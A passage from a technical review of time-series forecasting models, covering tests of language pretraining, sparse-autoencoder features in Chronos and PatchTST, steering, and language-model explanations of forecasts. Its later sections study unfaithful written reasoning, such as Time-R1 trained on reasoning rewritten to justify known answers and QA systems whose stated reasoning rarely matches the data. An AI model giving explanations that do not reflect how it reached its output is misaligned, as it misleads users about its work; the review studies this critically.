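| Pretrained GPT-2 with prompt | 0.471 | 0.524 | 0.491 | 0.548 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 without prompt | 0.488 | 0.673 | 0.511 | 0.626 |
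| Random weights | 0.575 | 0.820 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| No GPT-2 | 0.493 | 0.761 | 0.577 | 0.694 |

Removing the prompt eliminates much of the frozen GPT-2's advantage. On familiar datasets, the remaining advantage is the difference between 0.488 and 0.493. On new datasets, removing it reduces the advantage of 0.237 by 0.149.

This could be the best evidence so far that language helps, because the prompt describes the dataset in words, mentioning oil temperature and power load for the ETT data. But the prompt also gives the minimum, maximum and median of the 512 input readings, which restore information about the level that normalisation removes from the patches. A model with no knowledge of language could use those three numbers if it received them directly. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the numbers and swapping the descriptions, for example by describing wind data as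 exchange rates. If the errors stayed the same, the improvement would not come from the descriptions.

The averages for new datasets depend heavily on wind power and NASDAQ share data. Without these two, the average error is 0.383 with the frozen GPT-2 and 0.405 with no GPT-2. Each NASDAQ series has 1,244 steps. At the longest horizon, a test window takes up 1,232 of them (512 for the input and 720 for the forecast), so each series has only 13 overlapping windows. The largest drop in MSE in the study, from 1.854 to 0.735, is for NASDAQ at this horizon and therefore rests on very little data. Qiu and colleagues also used a single fixed random seed.

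GPT-2's advantage grew with shifting, a measure of how the distribution of values changes over time, both on the real datasets and on synthetic series with controlled shifting. In a further test, a small trained component called a router sent each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. With a frozen GPT-2, 17% of patches went through it on ETTh1, 73% on ETTm2 and 84% on air-quality data from Beijing. When GPT-2 had random weights, the share on the new datasets fell to between 14% and 26%.

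The router helps with explanation by identifying the patches for which a label inside GPT-2 could matter, which would be about one in six on ETTh1. The exact percentages need some caution because a penalty during training pulled the share of patches sent through GPT-2 towards 50%. A patch that passes through GPT-2 may also benefit from its general handling of sequences without any use of word meanings.

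Newer language models did not improve the forecasts much. Two sizes of Qwen-3, a 2025 model family, forecast slightly worse than GPT-2, from 2019, in the frozen design and slightly better in the trained design. If accuracy came mainly from knowledge learned from text, a much better language model should forecast better, unless the layers that connect it to the series prevent this. The largest language model in any of these ablations is Llama-7B, from 2023.

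### What pretraining on text might transfer

Pretraining on text could help a network forecast without teaching it any relevant facts. Sentences contain repetitions and long-range dependencies, and a network that has learned to track these might adapt quickly to numeric series. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. They assign each value to one of 1,024 bins, much as Chronos does, and train Qwen3-0.6B to forecast, starting from either pretrained or random weights.

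When all parameters could change, the random network needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the pretrained one to reach the same CRPS. Roger and colleagues attribute this partly to the gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the parameters. In the pretrained network, different series pushed in similar directions from the first step. In the random network, the directions had little in common until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when its error began to fall. The pretrained network's advantage was strongest early in training, so it is better evidence about the speed of learning than about the accuracy of a fully trained forecaster.

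In a second experiment, Roger and colleagues generated curves from text without any forecasting. They passed 1,920 stretches of Wikipedia text through the original Qwen and used one linear map to turn each token's hidden states into a number, training the map to make each resulting curve resemble some real series from a collection of 10,000. The curves' closest matches included 686 different series. This number fell to 54 when the model had random weights and to 4 when random tokens replaced the text, so the variety depends on both pretraining and meaningful text. But resemblance is a loose standard, and each curve could match any of the many series in the collection. The researchers then used the curves to forecast, by finding the one that best matched the first half of a series. The average error was 16% lower than for repeating the last value, but the curve was more accurate in only 37%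 of cases.

Roger and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the hidden states transfers, and they say explicitly that semantic knowledge does not. If they are right, labels such as "repetition" or "periodicity" could describe something real that a forecaster retains from training on text, but the label "office building" would remain unsupported.

*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reports a similar advantage for T5's pretrained weights over random ones, measured on validation data. It also tests Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. Flan-T5 is better at language tasks, but its forecasting loss was higher than plain T5's throughout training, and higher than with random weights for the first 6 million training tokens. A model can evidently be better at language without being more useful for forecasting. Ansari and colleagues had found no benefit from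 T5's weights when they trained Chronos. The studies used different data and different amounts of training, and either difference may explain the disagreement.

### When the text contains something the numbers lack

All of these experiments use series whose past values contain most of the information a forecaster could have. Xu and colleagues argue that language is most valuable when news, company filings or policy announcements change the outlook before any effect appears in the data. Tan and colleagues don't consider language models useless for time series either, and recommend tasks that combine series with text.

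Suppose the manager of the invented building announces at eleven at night that it will stay closed the next day. The 24 readings don't include this information, so a purely numerical model would forecast the usual morning rise. A language model could use the notice to forecast a flat morning. Removing the language model would then raise the error because the forecast depended on the meaning of the text. A researcher could check this by changing "closed" to "open" in the notice and leaving the readings unchanged.

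## Labelled features found inside forecasting models

Removing a whole language model shows whether a forecasting system needs it, but to explain a single forecast, researchers must label the parts of the network that produced it and switch them off separately. Most attempts have used forecasters trained on numeric series, such as Chronos. Labelling features in these models can't show whether knowledge from text helps with forecasting, but the methods may carry over to language models, because the main tool for finding features was developed there. A mistake in measuring what a feature does would therefore mislead researchers about both Chronos and language models such as Llama.

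### Splitting a hidden state into features

A single coordinate of a hidden state rarely has one clear meaning. A common hypothesis, known as superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has coordinates by representing them as overlapping directions, of which only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rewriting each hidden state x as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Mishra uses a version called TopK:

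$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}},\ k\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. None of these steps uses words, so researchers have to label the features afterwards.

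Suppose a hidden state is (4, 2, 1) and four features have the directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (−1, 0, 0). If the constants are zero and each score is the dot product of the state with the direction, the scores are 4, 2, 1 and −4. With k = 2, the autoencoder keeps the two features with the highest scores, A and B, so the reconstruction is (4, 2, 0) and the 1 in the last coordinate is lost.

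A researcher measures a feature's effect by setting its score to zero and passing the altered reconstruction to the network's remaining layers. Suppose these layers add up the coordinates and the true value is 7.

| Vector passed on | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden state (4, 2, 1) | 7 | 0 |
| Full reconstruction (4, 2, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| Reconstruction without B (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 |
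| Reconstruction without D (4, 2, 0) | 6 | 1 |

Compared with the original network, removing B worsens the forecast by 3, but 1 of this is due to the autoencoder. Removing D also appears to worsen the forecast by 1, even though D was inactive. Comparing with the full reconstruction instead gives the correct effects, 2 for B and 0 for D.

### Labels for features in Chronos

Mishra trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters. Like the other 2024 models, it represents each scaled value as one of 4,094 bins. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes that the model is trained with a cross-entropy loss. This loss depends only on the probability assigned to the correct bin, so it is the same whether the remaining probability falls on neighbouring bins or distant ones. The model therefore has to learn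 from the series that adjacent bins represent similar values.

Chronos-T5-Large has a 24-layer encoder, which processes the context, and a 24-layer decoder, which produces the forecast. Mishra took hidden states from six points in the model. Five are the outputs of encoder layers 5, 11 and 23 and decoder layers 11 and 23, counting from zero. The sixth is the part of decoder layer 11 that uses the encoder's output. Each hidden state has 1,024 coordinates, and each autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which it uses 64 at a time.

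For the labels, Mishra ran Chronos on synthetic series with known properties, such as trends, cycles and sudden changes of level. Every feature received the label of the property that its activity correlated with most strongly. If no correlation reached a threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give, the feature counted as unknown. This produced labels for 8,462 of the 49,152 features, or 17.2%. The decoder features are mostly unlabelled, with shares between 3.1% and 5.5%, while the encoder varies widely:

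| Encoder layer | Features with a label | Active features | "Level shift up" | "Level shift down" | "Seasonality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 66 | 46 | 12 |
| 11 | 25.8% | 23.3% | 1,024 | fewer than 10 | 45 |
| 23 | 59.8% | 54.0% | 1,097 | 210 | 1,439 |

Mishra takes the large labelled share in the last layer as a sign that the layer represents a rich set of concepts. But the labelled share is almost the same as the active share in all three layers. Mishra doesn't say which data the active share comes from. If the two shares are comparable, nearly every feature that is ever active gets a label, and the labelled share differs between layers mainly because the number of active features does. Passing a threshold that excludes so few active features is also weak evidence that a label fits well.

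The labels in layer 11 are also lopsided, with more than a thousand features labelled for a rise and fewer than ten for a fall. A network that detects sudden changes would be expected to detect both about equally often. One possible reason for the imbalance is that some of the features labelled for a rise respond to high values. After a jump from 30 to 60 kilowatts, all later readings are high, so a feature that is active whenever the load is high would correlate with "level shift up" without detecting the jump. Comparing the feature's activity on a series that jumps to 60 and one that was always at 60 could show whether it responds to the jump or to the high load, provided that 60 had the same scaled value in both series.

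### Whether every feature affects the forecast

Mishra then removed single features in the three encoder layers and measured the CRPS of 64-step forecasts on ETT data. All 392 removals made the CRPS worse. Mishra concludes that the forecasts depend on every one of them, and that the remaining features can't replace the lost information. Mishra also removed the features cumulatively.

| Encoder layer | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS, one removed | Largest rise, one removed | CRPS during cumulative removal |
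|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | from 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | from 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | from 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | from 3.59 to 3.58 |

The larger run in the last layer accounts for more than half of the 392 removals, and its results are hard to reconcile with Mishra's conclusion. Removing any single feature worsened the CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, but removing all 200 together left it almost unchanged. Redundancy among the features would produce the opposite pattern, with little harm from removing any one but much more from removing them all. Mishra suggests that the last layer contains features that help with other kinds of data but not with ETT. That could explain why removing many of them does no harm, but not why removing any single one worsens the CRPS by about the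 same amount.

Error added by the autoencoder's reconstruction would explain both results. If reconstruction alone raises the CRPS by about 2.37, every single removal will appear to raise it by that much when compared with the untouched network, as with D in the small example. The cumulative curve would already include this increase at its start, so it could stay flat. This is an inference, not something Mishra reports. Mishra calls the reference value "original" CRPS but doesn't specify whether the autoencoder was in place when measuring it.

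The inference could be checked by running the untouched Chronos on the windows of the larger run, where its CRPS should be about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22. That would mean that inserting the autoencoder nearly tripled the error. The smaller runs give mixed support. If the untouched model also scores 1.22 on their windows, the cumulative curve in layer 11 starts 1.39 above that value, close to the median increase of 1.26 from removing a single feature. In layer 5 the curve starts 5.83 above it, far more than the median increase of 0.95. But the curves may begin with one feature already removed, so an influential first feature could explain the gap in layer 5.

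The two runs in layer 23 also gave different results. The standard deviation of the measured effects was 2.07 in the smaller run and 0.03 in the larger one, a ratio of about 70. The larger run used four times as many windows and twice as many forecast samples, which should reduce random error by a factor of about three at most. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in which features they included.

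Damage common to all removals can't explain the largest effects. Removing feature 4616 in layer 11 raised the CRPS by 38.61, about thirty times the median for that layer, and removing features cumulatively from that layer also did severe damage, so Chronos does seem to depend on some directions in its middle layers. But removing 64 features together led to a CRPS of 25.32, less damage than removing 4616 alone. If 4616 was among those 64, some of the other removals must have offset its effect. Part of the damage may come from leaving the later layers with an unusual hidden state rather than from losing a particular piece of information.

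Mishra also doesn't link the damage to a label, and doesn't report the label of feature 4616. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes because level-shift labels are common in the layer where removals did the most harm, but about three quarters of the features in that layer have no label. It would be more direct to compare the harm from removing "level shift" and "seasonality" features within the layer. The paper doesn't link to code, but the weights of Chronos are public, so another team could train new autoencoders and measure the harm from removing features against the full reconstruction.

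### Studies that report the reconstruction cost

Two later studies of PatchTST separate the error introduced by the autoencoder from the effect of a feature. PatchTST is a transformer that takes in a series as patches, or short segments, and learns to forecast from numbers alone. *TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) trains an autoencoder of the same name on a frozen PatchTST. Some of its features are shared by all variables in a dataset, and others are specific to one variable, such as oil temperature. Training also discourages changes in the active features between similar neighbouring patches.

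Liu and Xie define the cost of removing feature i as

$$\text{cost}_i = E\big[\ell(f(\hat{h}^{(-i)}),y)-\ell(f(\hat{h}),y)\big],$$

where ĥ is the full reconstruction, ĥ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the reconstruction without the feature, f is the rest of the forecaster and ℓ is the error against the true values y. An inactive feature then costs exactly zero. They also report how much the reconstruction alone moves the forecast. On ETTh1, a normalised measure of this shift is 0.0051 for TSAE and 0.0108 for a TopK autoencoder. TSAE had the smallest shift of five autoencoders on all four datasets, but it has an advantage in this comparison because only its training includes a phase that rewards it for preserving the forecast.

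Liu and Xie label features by correlating their activity with measurable properties of the patches. In a case study on ETTh1, two features shared by all variables tracked absolute slope, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72. Two variable-specific features tracked volatility, both with a correlation of 0.60. A feature that tracks absolute slope responds to a steep patch whether it rises or falls, which matters when using the feature to explain a forecast. These four examples don't represent the typical feature, because Liu and Xie chose them for their high correlations.

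They then removed such features and, for comparison, a control feature that was active about as often but fitted the property less well. The ratios below are the change in the forecast from removing the chosen feature divided by the change from removing the control.

| Type of feature | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all variables | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| Specific to one variable | 2.97 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

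The comparison is much better evidence than an effect measured without a control, but it uses only one trained version of TSAE per dataset and twelve strongly activating examples per feature. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee good labels. On ETTh2, reconstructions from an autoencoder called JumpReLU changed the forecast almost twice as much as TSAE's did, yet JumpReLU's features correlated better with the measured properties (0.75 compared with 0.57).

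Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, asks whether a forecasting model needs a large set of overlapping features. A single-layer PatchTST was about as accurate as published three-layer versions on several of the eight benchmarks, but less accurate on others, such as Traffic. Yıldırım trained autoencoders on the activations inside the single-layer model's MLP. For the ETT datasets, these activations have 32 dimensions, and the autoencoders had between 16 and 128 features.

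Replacing the model's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed the MSE by −1% to about +3.3%, depending on the dataset and horizon. The largest and smallest autoencoders differed by only 0.214% on average. Multiplying the ten most active features by five moved the forecasts by an average of about 0.031 in normalised units. On ETTh1, the shift was about a twentieth of the model's usual absolute error.

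Yıldırım concludes that competitive accuracy on these benchmarks doesn't require superposition. The finding applies only to the MLP of a small network trained separately on each dataset, so it doesn't rule out superposition in Chronos. But it makes a large feature set harder to interpret when the test data are as regular as ETT. If 16 features are enough to preserve the forecast, 128 features with different labels may just divide the same information more finely. The finding also means a feature can reliably track something in the series but hardly affect the output.

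*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as death in hospital, from 48 hours of intensive-care records. These networks don't forecast future values. Each of the autoencoder's 1,280 features covers a small set of the 132 to 135 clinical variables and up to four periods of time. A language model gives each feature a clinical name, based on a summary of the feature and its strongest examples.

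Four clinicians found the resulting dictionary plausible, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 on a Likert scale. In separate tests on five networks, removing the patient data that the method marked as important changed the predictions more than removing the data marked by competing methods did on four of them. Such tests can support the method's choice of data, but not the names the language model gave to the features. If the language model had called a feature "kidney failure" when the network was responding to how often staff ordered blood tests, removing those tests would still change the prediction.

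### Steering a forecast by adding a concept

Steering turns the procedure around. Instead of removing a feature and looking for damage, the researcher adds a concept to the hidden states and checks whether it appears in the output. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, do this with Chronos and with MOMENT, a network trained to fill in missing patches of a series. For each layer i, they compute the coordinate-wise median of the hidden states for many synthetic series with the concept and for many constant series. The difference is the steering vector S_i, and they add a multiple of it to the hidden states of a new series:

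$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda S_i.$$

Suppose rising series have a median state of (3, 5) in some layer and constant series have (1, 5). The steering vector is then (2, 0). With λ = 0.1, a state of (1.2, 4) becomes (1.4, 4).

By steering Chronos, Wiliński and colleagues got it to forecast a rising trend, a periodic pattern, or both from a constant input. Chronos needed a steering strength (λ) of about 0.1, while 1 worked for MOMENT. Using means instead of medians made no notable difference, but they had to steer all tokens rather than just one. They also steered real heartbeat recordings from the normal class towards the abnormal one.

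These are effects on the output, which probes alone can't provide. They show that a vector computed from rising series is enough to create a rise, but not that Chronos uses this vector when it forecasts an ordinary rising series. For MOMENT, the result is less surprising than it looks. With λ = 1, the first shift alone gives a typical constant series the hidden state of a typical rising one, since

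$$M_{\text{constant}} + (M_{\text{rising}} - M_{\text{constant}}) = M_{\text{rising}}.$$

The later layers then receive roughly the input that a rising series would produce, along with the other differences between the two groups, such as a higher last value. A more specific test would steer a series that already has a daily cycle and check that the forecast gains a trend while keeping that cycle the same.

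Real data give a less favourable picture. For Toto, the forecaster for computer-monitoring data, the October 2026 audit *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* gives these average F1 scores:

| Property of the series | Probe on Toto | Best model on raw readings | Probe on Toto with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval, short or medium | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 |
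| Part of the computer system | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 |

Only the top two properties are easier to recover from Toto than from the raw readings. This advantage doesn't prove that Toto adds information about them, because the models for the raw readings had just 500 training series.

In the audit, the researchers tested whether burstiness, a property that a probe can read from Toto's hidden states, also affects the forecast. Burstiness is how far the next stretch of a series strays from its usual level. They blended the last-layer hidden states of a calm series with those of either a bursty series or a randomly chosen one. Blending in the bursty series raised the probe's estimate more often than blending in the random one, as intended. But at all three blending strengths, it made the forecast burstier than the random one did in fewer than half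 of the cases on average.

This doesn't contradict the steering results, because Wiliński and colleagues changed many layers at once and used simple synthetic patterns. The two donors for Toto may also have differed in more than burstiness. A comparison in MOMENT with more closely matched donors gave a similar result, though it measured forecast error instead of burstiness. Success in steering one labelled property may therefore not show that another readable property influences the forecast.

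### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the autoencoder method itself. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation based on examples of text where the feature was active. The same model then had to judge, using the explanation, whether the tokens marked in an example were the ones where the feature was active.

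For many of the larger models, the explanations scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. With fixed embeddings, the word "river" has a recognisable hidden state even in a random network, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word and Llama can describe that feature correctly.

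Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differ in the kind of features they contain. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they are more abstract. Average explanation scores don't reflect this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the language model's trained weights and restrict the autoencoder instead. In some versions, the feature directions stay at or near their random starting values. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of explanations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of targeted edits to the model's answers, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored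 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial hidden states composed of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The TopK type, which Mishra used, recovered 43%. All four mostly found the common features. In a forecasting model, an autoencoder could therefore find many features for the daily cycle but none for the public holiday that someone wants explained.

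Mishra reports no random-weight control, which is a particularly important omission because of how Chronos encodes values. Each token stands for a narrow range of values, so a copy of Chronos with random weights could easily have features that activate on high readings. Those features would correlate with "level shift up" on synthetic series for the reason given earlier. If the random copy had a similar number of labelled features, the labels would mostly describe the input.

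The same problem would arise for a language model that continues a series as digits. Its input consists almost entirely of ten digits and a separator, so single-token features would be easy to find and describe. In the load that repeats 20, 35, 60, 45, a feature that responds to the digit 6 is active at every peak, and someone could label it "daily maximum". A researcher could check the label by adding 40 to every reading, giving 60, 75, 100, 85, while keeping the scaling fixed. A feature for the maximum should then be active at 100, while one for the digit 6 would be active at 60, the lowest reading.

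## Explanations of forecasts written in words

Feature labels describe parts of a network, so someone still has to turn them into an explanation of a particular forecast. A language model can write the explanation directly, for example "the building's demand will fall overnight because people go home." What this explanation can reveal depends on which model writes it and whether it does so before or after the forecast.

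### Who writes the explanation, and from what

Suppose LLMTime has forecast 33, 30, 29 and 26, and a user then asks the same model for its reasons. While writing its answer, the model can attend to the readings, the forecast and the hidden states it computed for both, so it may have some information about how it chose the digits. But it could write a plausible explanation from the readings and the forecast alone, and nothing forces it to use the hidden states. LLMTime also reports the median of many continuations at each hour, so the model may never have written those four numbers together.

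A model can also reason in text before it forecasts. That text becomes part of the input the model uses to compute the forecast, so the text can influence the forecast but doesn't have to. In the remaining case, a language model explains the output of another forecaster, which may be a statistical formula that produces no text.

| Case | What the explaining model can draw on | Can the text change the forecast? |
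|---|---|---|
| A model explains its own forecast afterwards | Series, forecast, its own hidden states | No |
| A model reasons before it forecasts | Series, its own hidden states | Yes |
| A language model explains another forecaster | Series, forecast, any analysis supplied with them | No |

A researcher could test the explanations a model writes after forecasting by asking it to explain a forecast it didn't make. For example, if the model forecast a decline, the researcher could tell it that it forecast 43, 45, 47 and 49, and ask why. If the model explains the invented rise as readily as the real decline, its explanations probably don't depend on how it made the forecast.

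### XForecast

Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *XForecast*, deal with the case of another forecaster. They score an explanation by its simulatability, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's forecast:

1. The forecaster receives the history of a series and produces a forecast F.
2. The explainer, a language model, receives the history and F and writes an explanation.
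3. A reader receives the history and the explanation, but not F, and makes a forecast F′.
4. The score is the distance between F and F′, so lower is better.

The true future plays no part, because even a bad forecast can have a good explanation. GPT-4 stands in for a human reader. As the distance, Aksu and colleagues use the symmetric mean absolute percentage error,

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{2\,|F_h-F'_h|}{|F_h|+|F'_h|},$$

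which runs from 0 for identical forecasts to 2.

The language model that writes the explanation receives the forecast and two lists. To make the first list, a program splits the history wherever the slope changes and records the mean, spread, slope and repetition of each segment. The second list gives the time steps that mattered most to the forecast, according to a separate attribution method. It is the model's only information about the forecaster apart from the forecast itself. The model summarises the first list and then interprets the forecast in two or three sentences without citing any numbers. Another prompt turns the explanation into a short tip, which the reader uses.

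These steps measure direct simulatability. An explanation could be useful for only one series, so Aksu and colleagues add a synthetic variant. GPT-4 writes a program that generates a new series to fit the explanation, the forecaster forecasts this series, and the reader tries to predict that forecast from the original explanation.

They tested five forecasters, including ARIMA (a classical statistical method) and PatchTST, on yearly series from three collections. Averaging their results over forecasters and collections gives the following:

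| What the reader receives | Direct | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| History and an explanation of a random forecast | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| History and an explanation of the real forecast | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The paper's main results table reverses the order of the two variants, but its comparison of explainers and its appendix match the order used here.

The middle row, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it, shows that an explanation of a random forecast achieves about three fifths of the improvement in the direct variant and about two thirds in the synthetic one. Such an explanation can't describe what the forecaster did, but the explainer has still seen the real history and is asked in one of its prompts for forecasting hints. Aksu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their pipeline to aid forecasting. Much of the score therefore comes from good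 advice about the series.

Even the rest of the improvement may come from describing the forecast rather than giving reasons for it. In one example, ARIMA forecast a nearly flat line after a sharp decline. The explanation mentioned a "rather flat trajectory", and the reader's distance dropped from 1.04 to 0.04. The reader only had to draw a flat line, without learning why ARIMA had produced one.

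Results also depend on which model reads the explanations. In a small trial, explanations reduced the distance between Llama-3-70B's predictions and ARIMA's forecasts from 0.17 to 0.16, while GPT-4's distance fell from 0.40 to 0.09. Explanations made Llama-3 slightly worse at predicting PatchTST's forecasts. Aksu and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the reader because it benefits from explanations. That is reasonable for comparing explanations with each other, but the same explanations would have looked almost useless with Llama-3.

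With GPT-4 as the reader, the average direct score (lower is better) was 0.19 for explanations written by GPT-4, 0.22 for those by Llama-3-70B, 0.28 for Mistral-7B, 0.31 for Vicuna-7B and 0.41 for Llama-2-70B. Aksu and colleagues conclude that skill with numbers matters more than size, because Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B scored better than Llama-2-70B, which is ten times larger. Five models is a small sample for this conclusion, and Aksu and colleagues note that GPT-4 may find its own explanations easier to follow.

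The comparison with people used 20 examples on which both variants agreed about whether the explanation was useful. Participants drew a forecast without the explanation and then another with it. Their accuracy improved by 5% with the explanations rated useful and fell by 11% with the others. Agreement between the scores and these changes was 0.42 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When participants saw the forecast and judged the explanation's usefulness directly, kappa was 0.58. Both values indicate moderate agreement, but the examples exclude cases where the two variants disagreed.

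### A good prediction from a wrong explanation

An explanation that is wrong about the model can also score highly. Suppose the history is two weeks of days like the building's, and the forecaster copies yesterday's values. Its forecast for five to eight tomorrow evening is 67, 72, 71 and 65, and the explanation is "demand peaks at six each evening". A reader who would otherwise have repeated the last value, 35, now looks up the usual evening level and predicts 66, 72, 70 and 65. The distance between the reader's prediction and the forecast drops from 0.65 to less than 0.01.

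The explanation is true of the building and lets the reader predict the forecast almost perfectly, but the forecaster has no rule about six o'clock, so the reader's predictions become less accurate when yesterday was unusual. If everyone had left two hours early yesterday, the load from five to eight might have been 71, 65, 54 and 43. The forecaster would copy these values, but the reader would still predict 66, 72, 70 and 65, and the distance would rise to 0.21. The explanation "the forecast repeats yesterday" would have let the reader predict both forecasts.

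The synthetic variant would probably miss the error. GPT-4 would generate a new series that fits the explanation, with a peak at six every evening, and copying yesterday's values would give the same forecast for that series as following the rule. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to choose a series for which the explanation and competing explanations predict different forecasts. Simulatability on ordinary days shows that an explanation is useful on those days, which may matter to a building manager, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

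### Descriptions too vague to apply

Readers may also fail to apply an explanation that is correct. In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues studied this for a classifier that labels whole time series. They gave GPT-5.1 plots of three example series per class and had it write rules with terms such as "sharp drop" and "plateau". GPT-5.1 then predicted the classifier's decisions on new series, using either the examples or the rules. Twenty computer science students did a similar task on two of the datasets, using either the examples alone or the examples and rules together. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the classifier.

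| Dataset | GPT-5.1, examples | GPT-5.1, rules | Students, examples | Students, examples and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 70% | 97% | 80% | 93% |
| UMD | 38% | 92% | – | – |
| ECG200 | 70% | 67% | 77% | 79% |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 58% | 57% | – | – |

Rules helped a great deal where the classes differ in one clear place, such as the early part of the Chinatown series, but on average they did not help where the difference is spread over several stretches. On ECG200 the students' accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The students saw the rules that had worked best for GPT-5.1, so typical rules might help less.

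Martí-Pérez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to vagueness, which makes a rule pleasant to read but hard to apply near a decision boundary. For example, a classifier might mark a day as "early closing" if the building's load at 8 p.m. is below 60 kilowatts, and be explained by the rule "low load in the evening". Readers will agree with the classifier at 40 and 72 kilowatts, but at 58 and 62 they have to guess, even though the rule is true. Forecast explanations have the same weakness if they omit numbers, as XForecast requires. "A moderate decline" fits a forecast of 32, 30, 28 and 28 as well as one of 34, 33, 33 and 32.

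### Reasoning before the forecast

When a model reasons before forecasting, researchers can edit its reasoning and see how this affects the forecast. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* with Time-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained to write an analysis before it forecasts, usually 96 steps ahead.

Time-R1's training gives some reason to be suspicious of its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, first forecast each training series. The researchers then gave it the true future values and had it revise its reasoning to lead to them. Time-R1 learned from 3,000 of these texts, which justify an answer already known. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the format and length of its output and for the accuracy of its forecasts. No reward depended on whether the reasoning was correct.

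At test time, Zhou and colleagues replaced the reasoning with text written for another series, or reversed its main conclusions, for instance by changing a rising trend to a falling one. They also trained a version that forecasts directly, without a reward for reasoning. The table gives the MSE in the data's original units and how much each change increased it.

| Text before the forecast | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Wind |
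|---|---|---|---|
| Time-R1's own reasoning | 5.88 | 5.67 | 1,354 |
| None | +3% | +4% | +7% |
| Reasoning about another series | +11% | +11% | +17% |
| Own reasoning with conclusions reversed | +14% | +15% | +22% |

The reasoning text evidently affects Time-R1's forecasts, since wrong reasoning harmed them more than having none. But reversing every main conclusion had only a modest effect. On ETTh1, the MSE with reversed reasoning was 6.70, still well below PatchTST's 9.30 in the same study. Most of the information behind the forecast must therefore come directly from the readings.

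The measurements also don't show whether the forecasts moved in the direction the edited text implies. For instance, changing "demand will keep falling" to "demand will rise" should raise the building's forecast, but the MSE could increase just as much if the forecast fell. Zhou and colleagues report only errors against the true values, so part of the increase may come from the mismatch between the text and the series. Comparing the forecasts before and after the edit would show which way they moved. Paraphrasing the text without changing its conclusions would show how much rewording alone increases the error.

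*TFRBench* (2026) is a benchmark that uses a language model to score the reasoning behind forecasts. It supplies reference reasoning for each series, refined until the resulting forecast beats a naive baseline. Models with higher reasoning scores also forecast more accurately. This correlation is compatible with faithful reasoning, but more capable models could simply be better at both forecasting and writing analyses.

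### Whether the stated causes match the data

In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) checked the written reasoning of two systems against the values in the series. TimeOmni-1 reads a series as text, and TimeOmni-VL reads it as an image. The tasks included forecasting and five kinds of question about series. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the reasoning, and its verdicts agreed with a human's on 96% of 240 statements.

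| Share that passes | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Individual statements about the series that the data support | 49% | 50% |
| Whole texts with adequate factual support | 2% | 11% |
| Whole texts with valid inferences | 27% | 34% |
| Whole texts whose conclusion matches the final answer | 64% | 92% |

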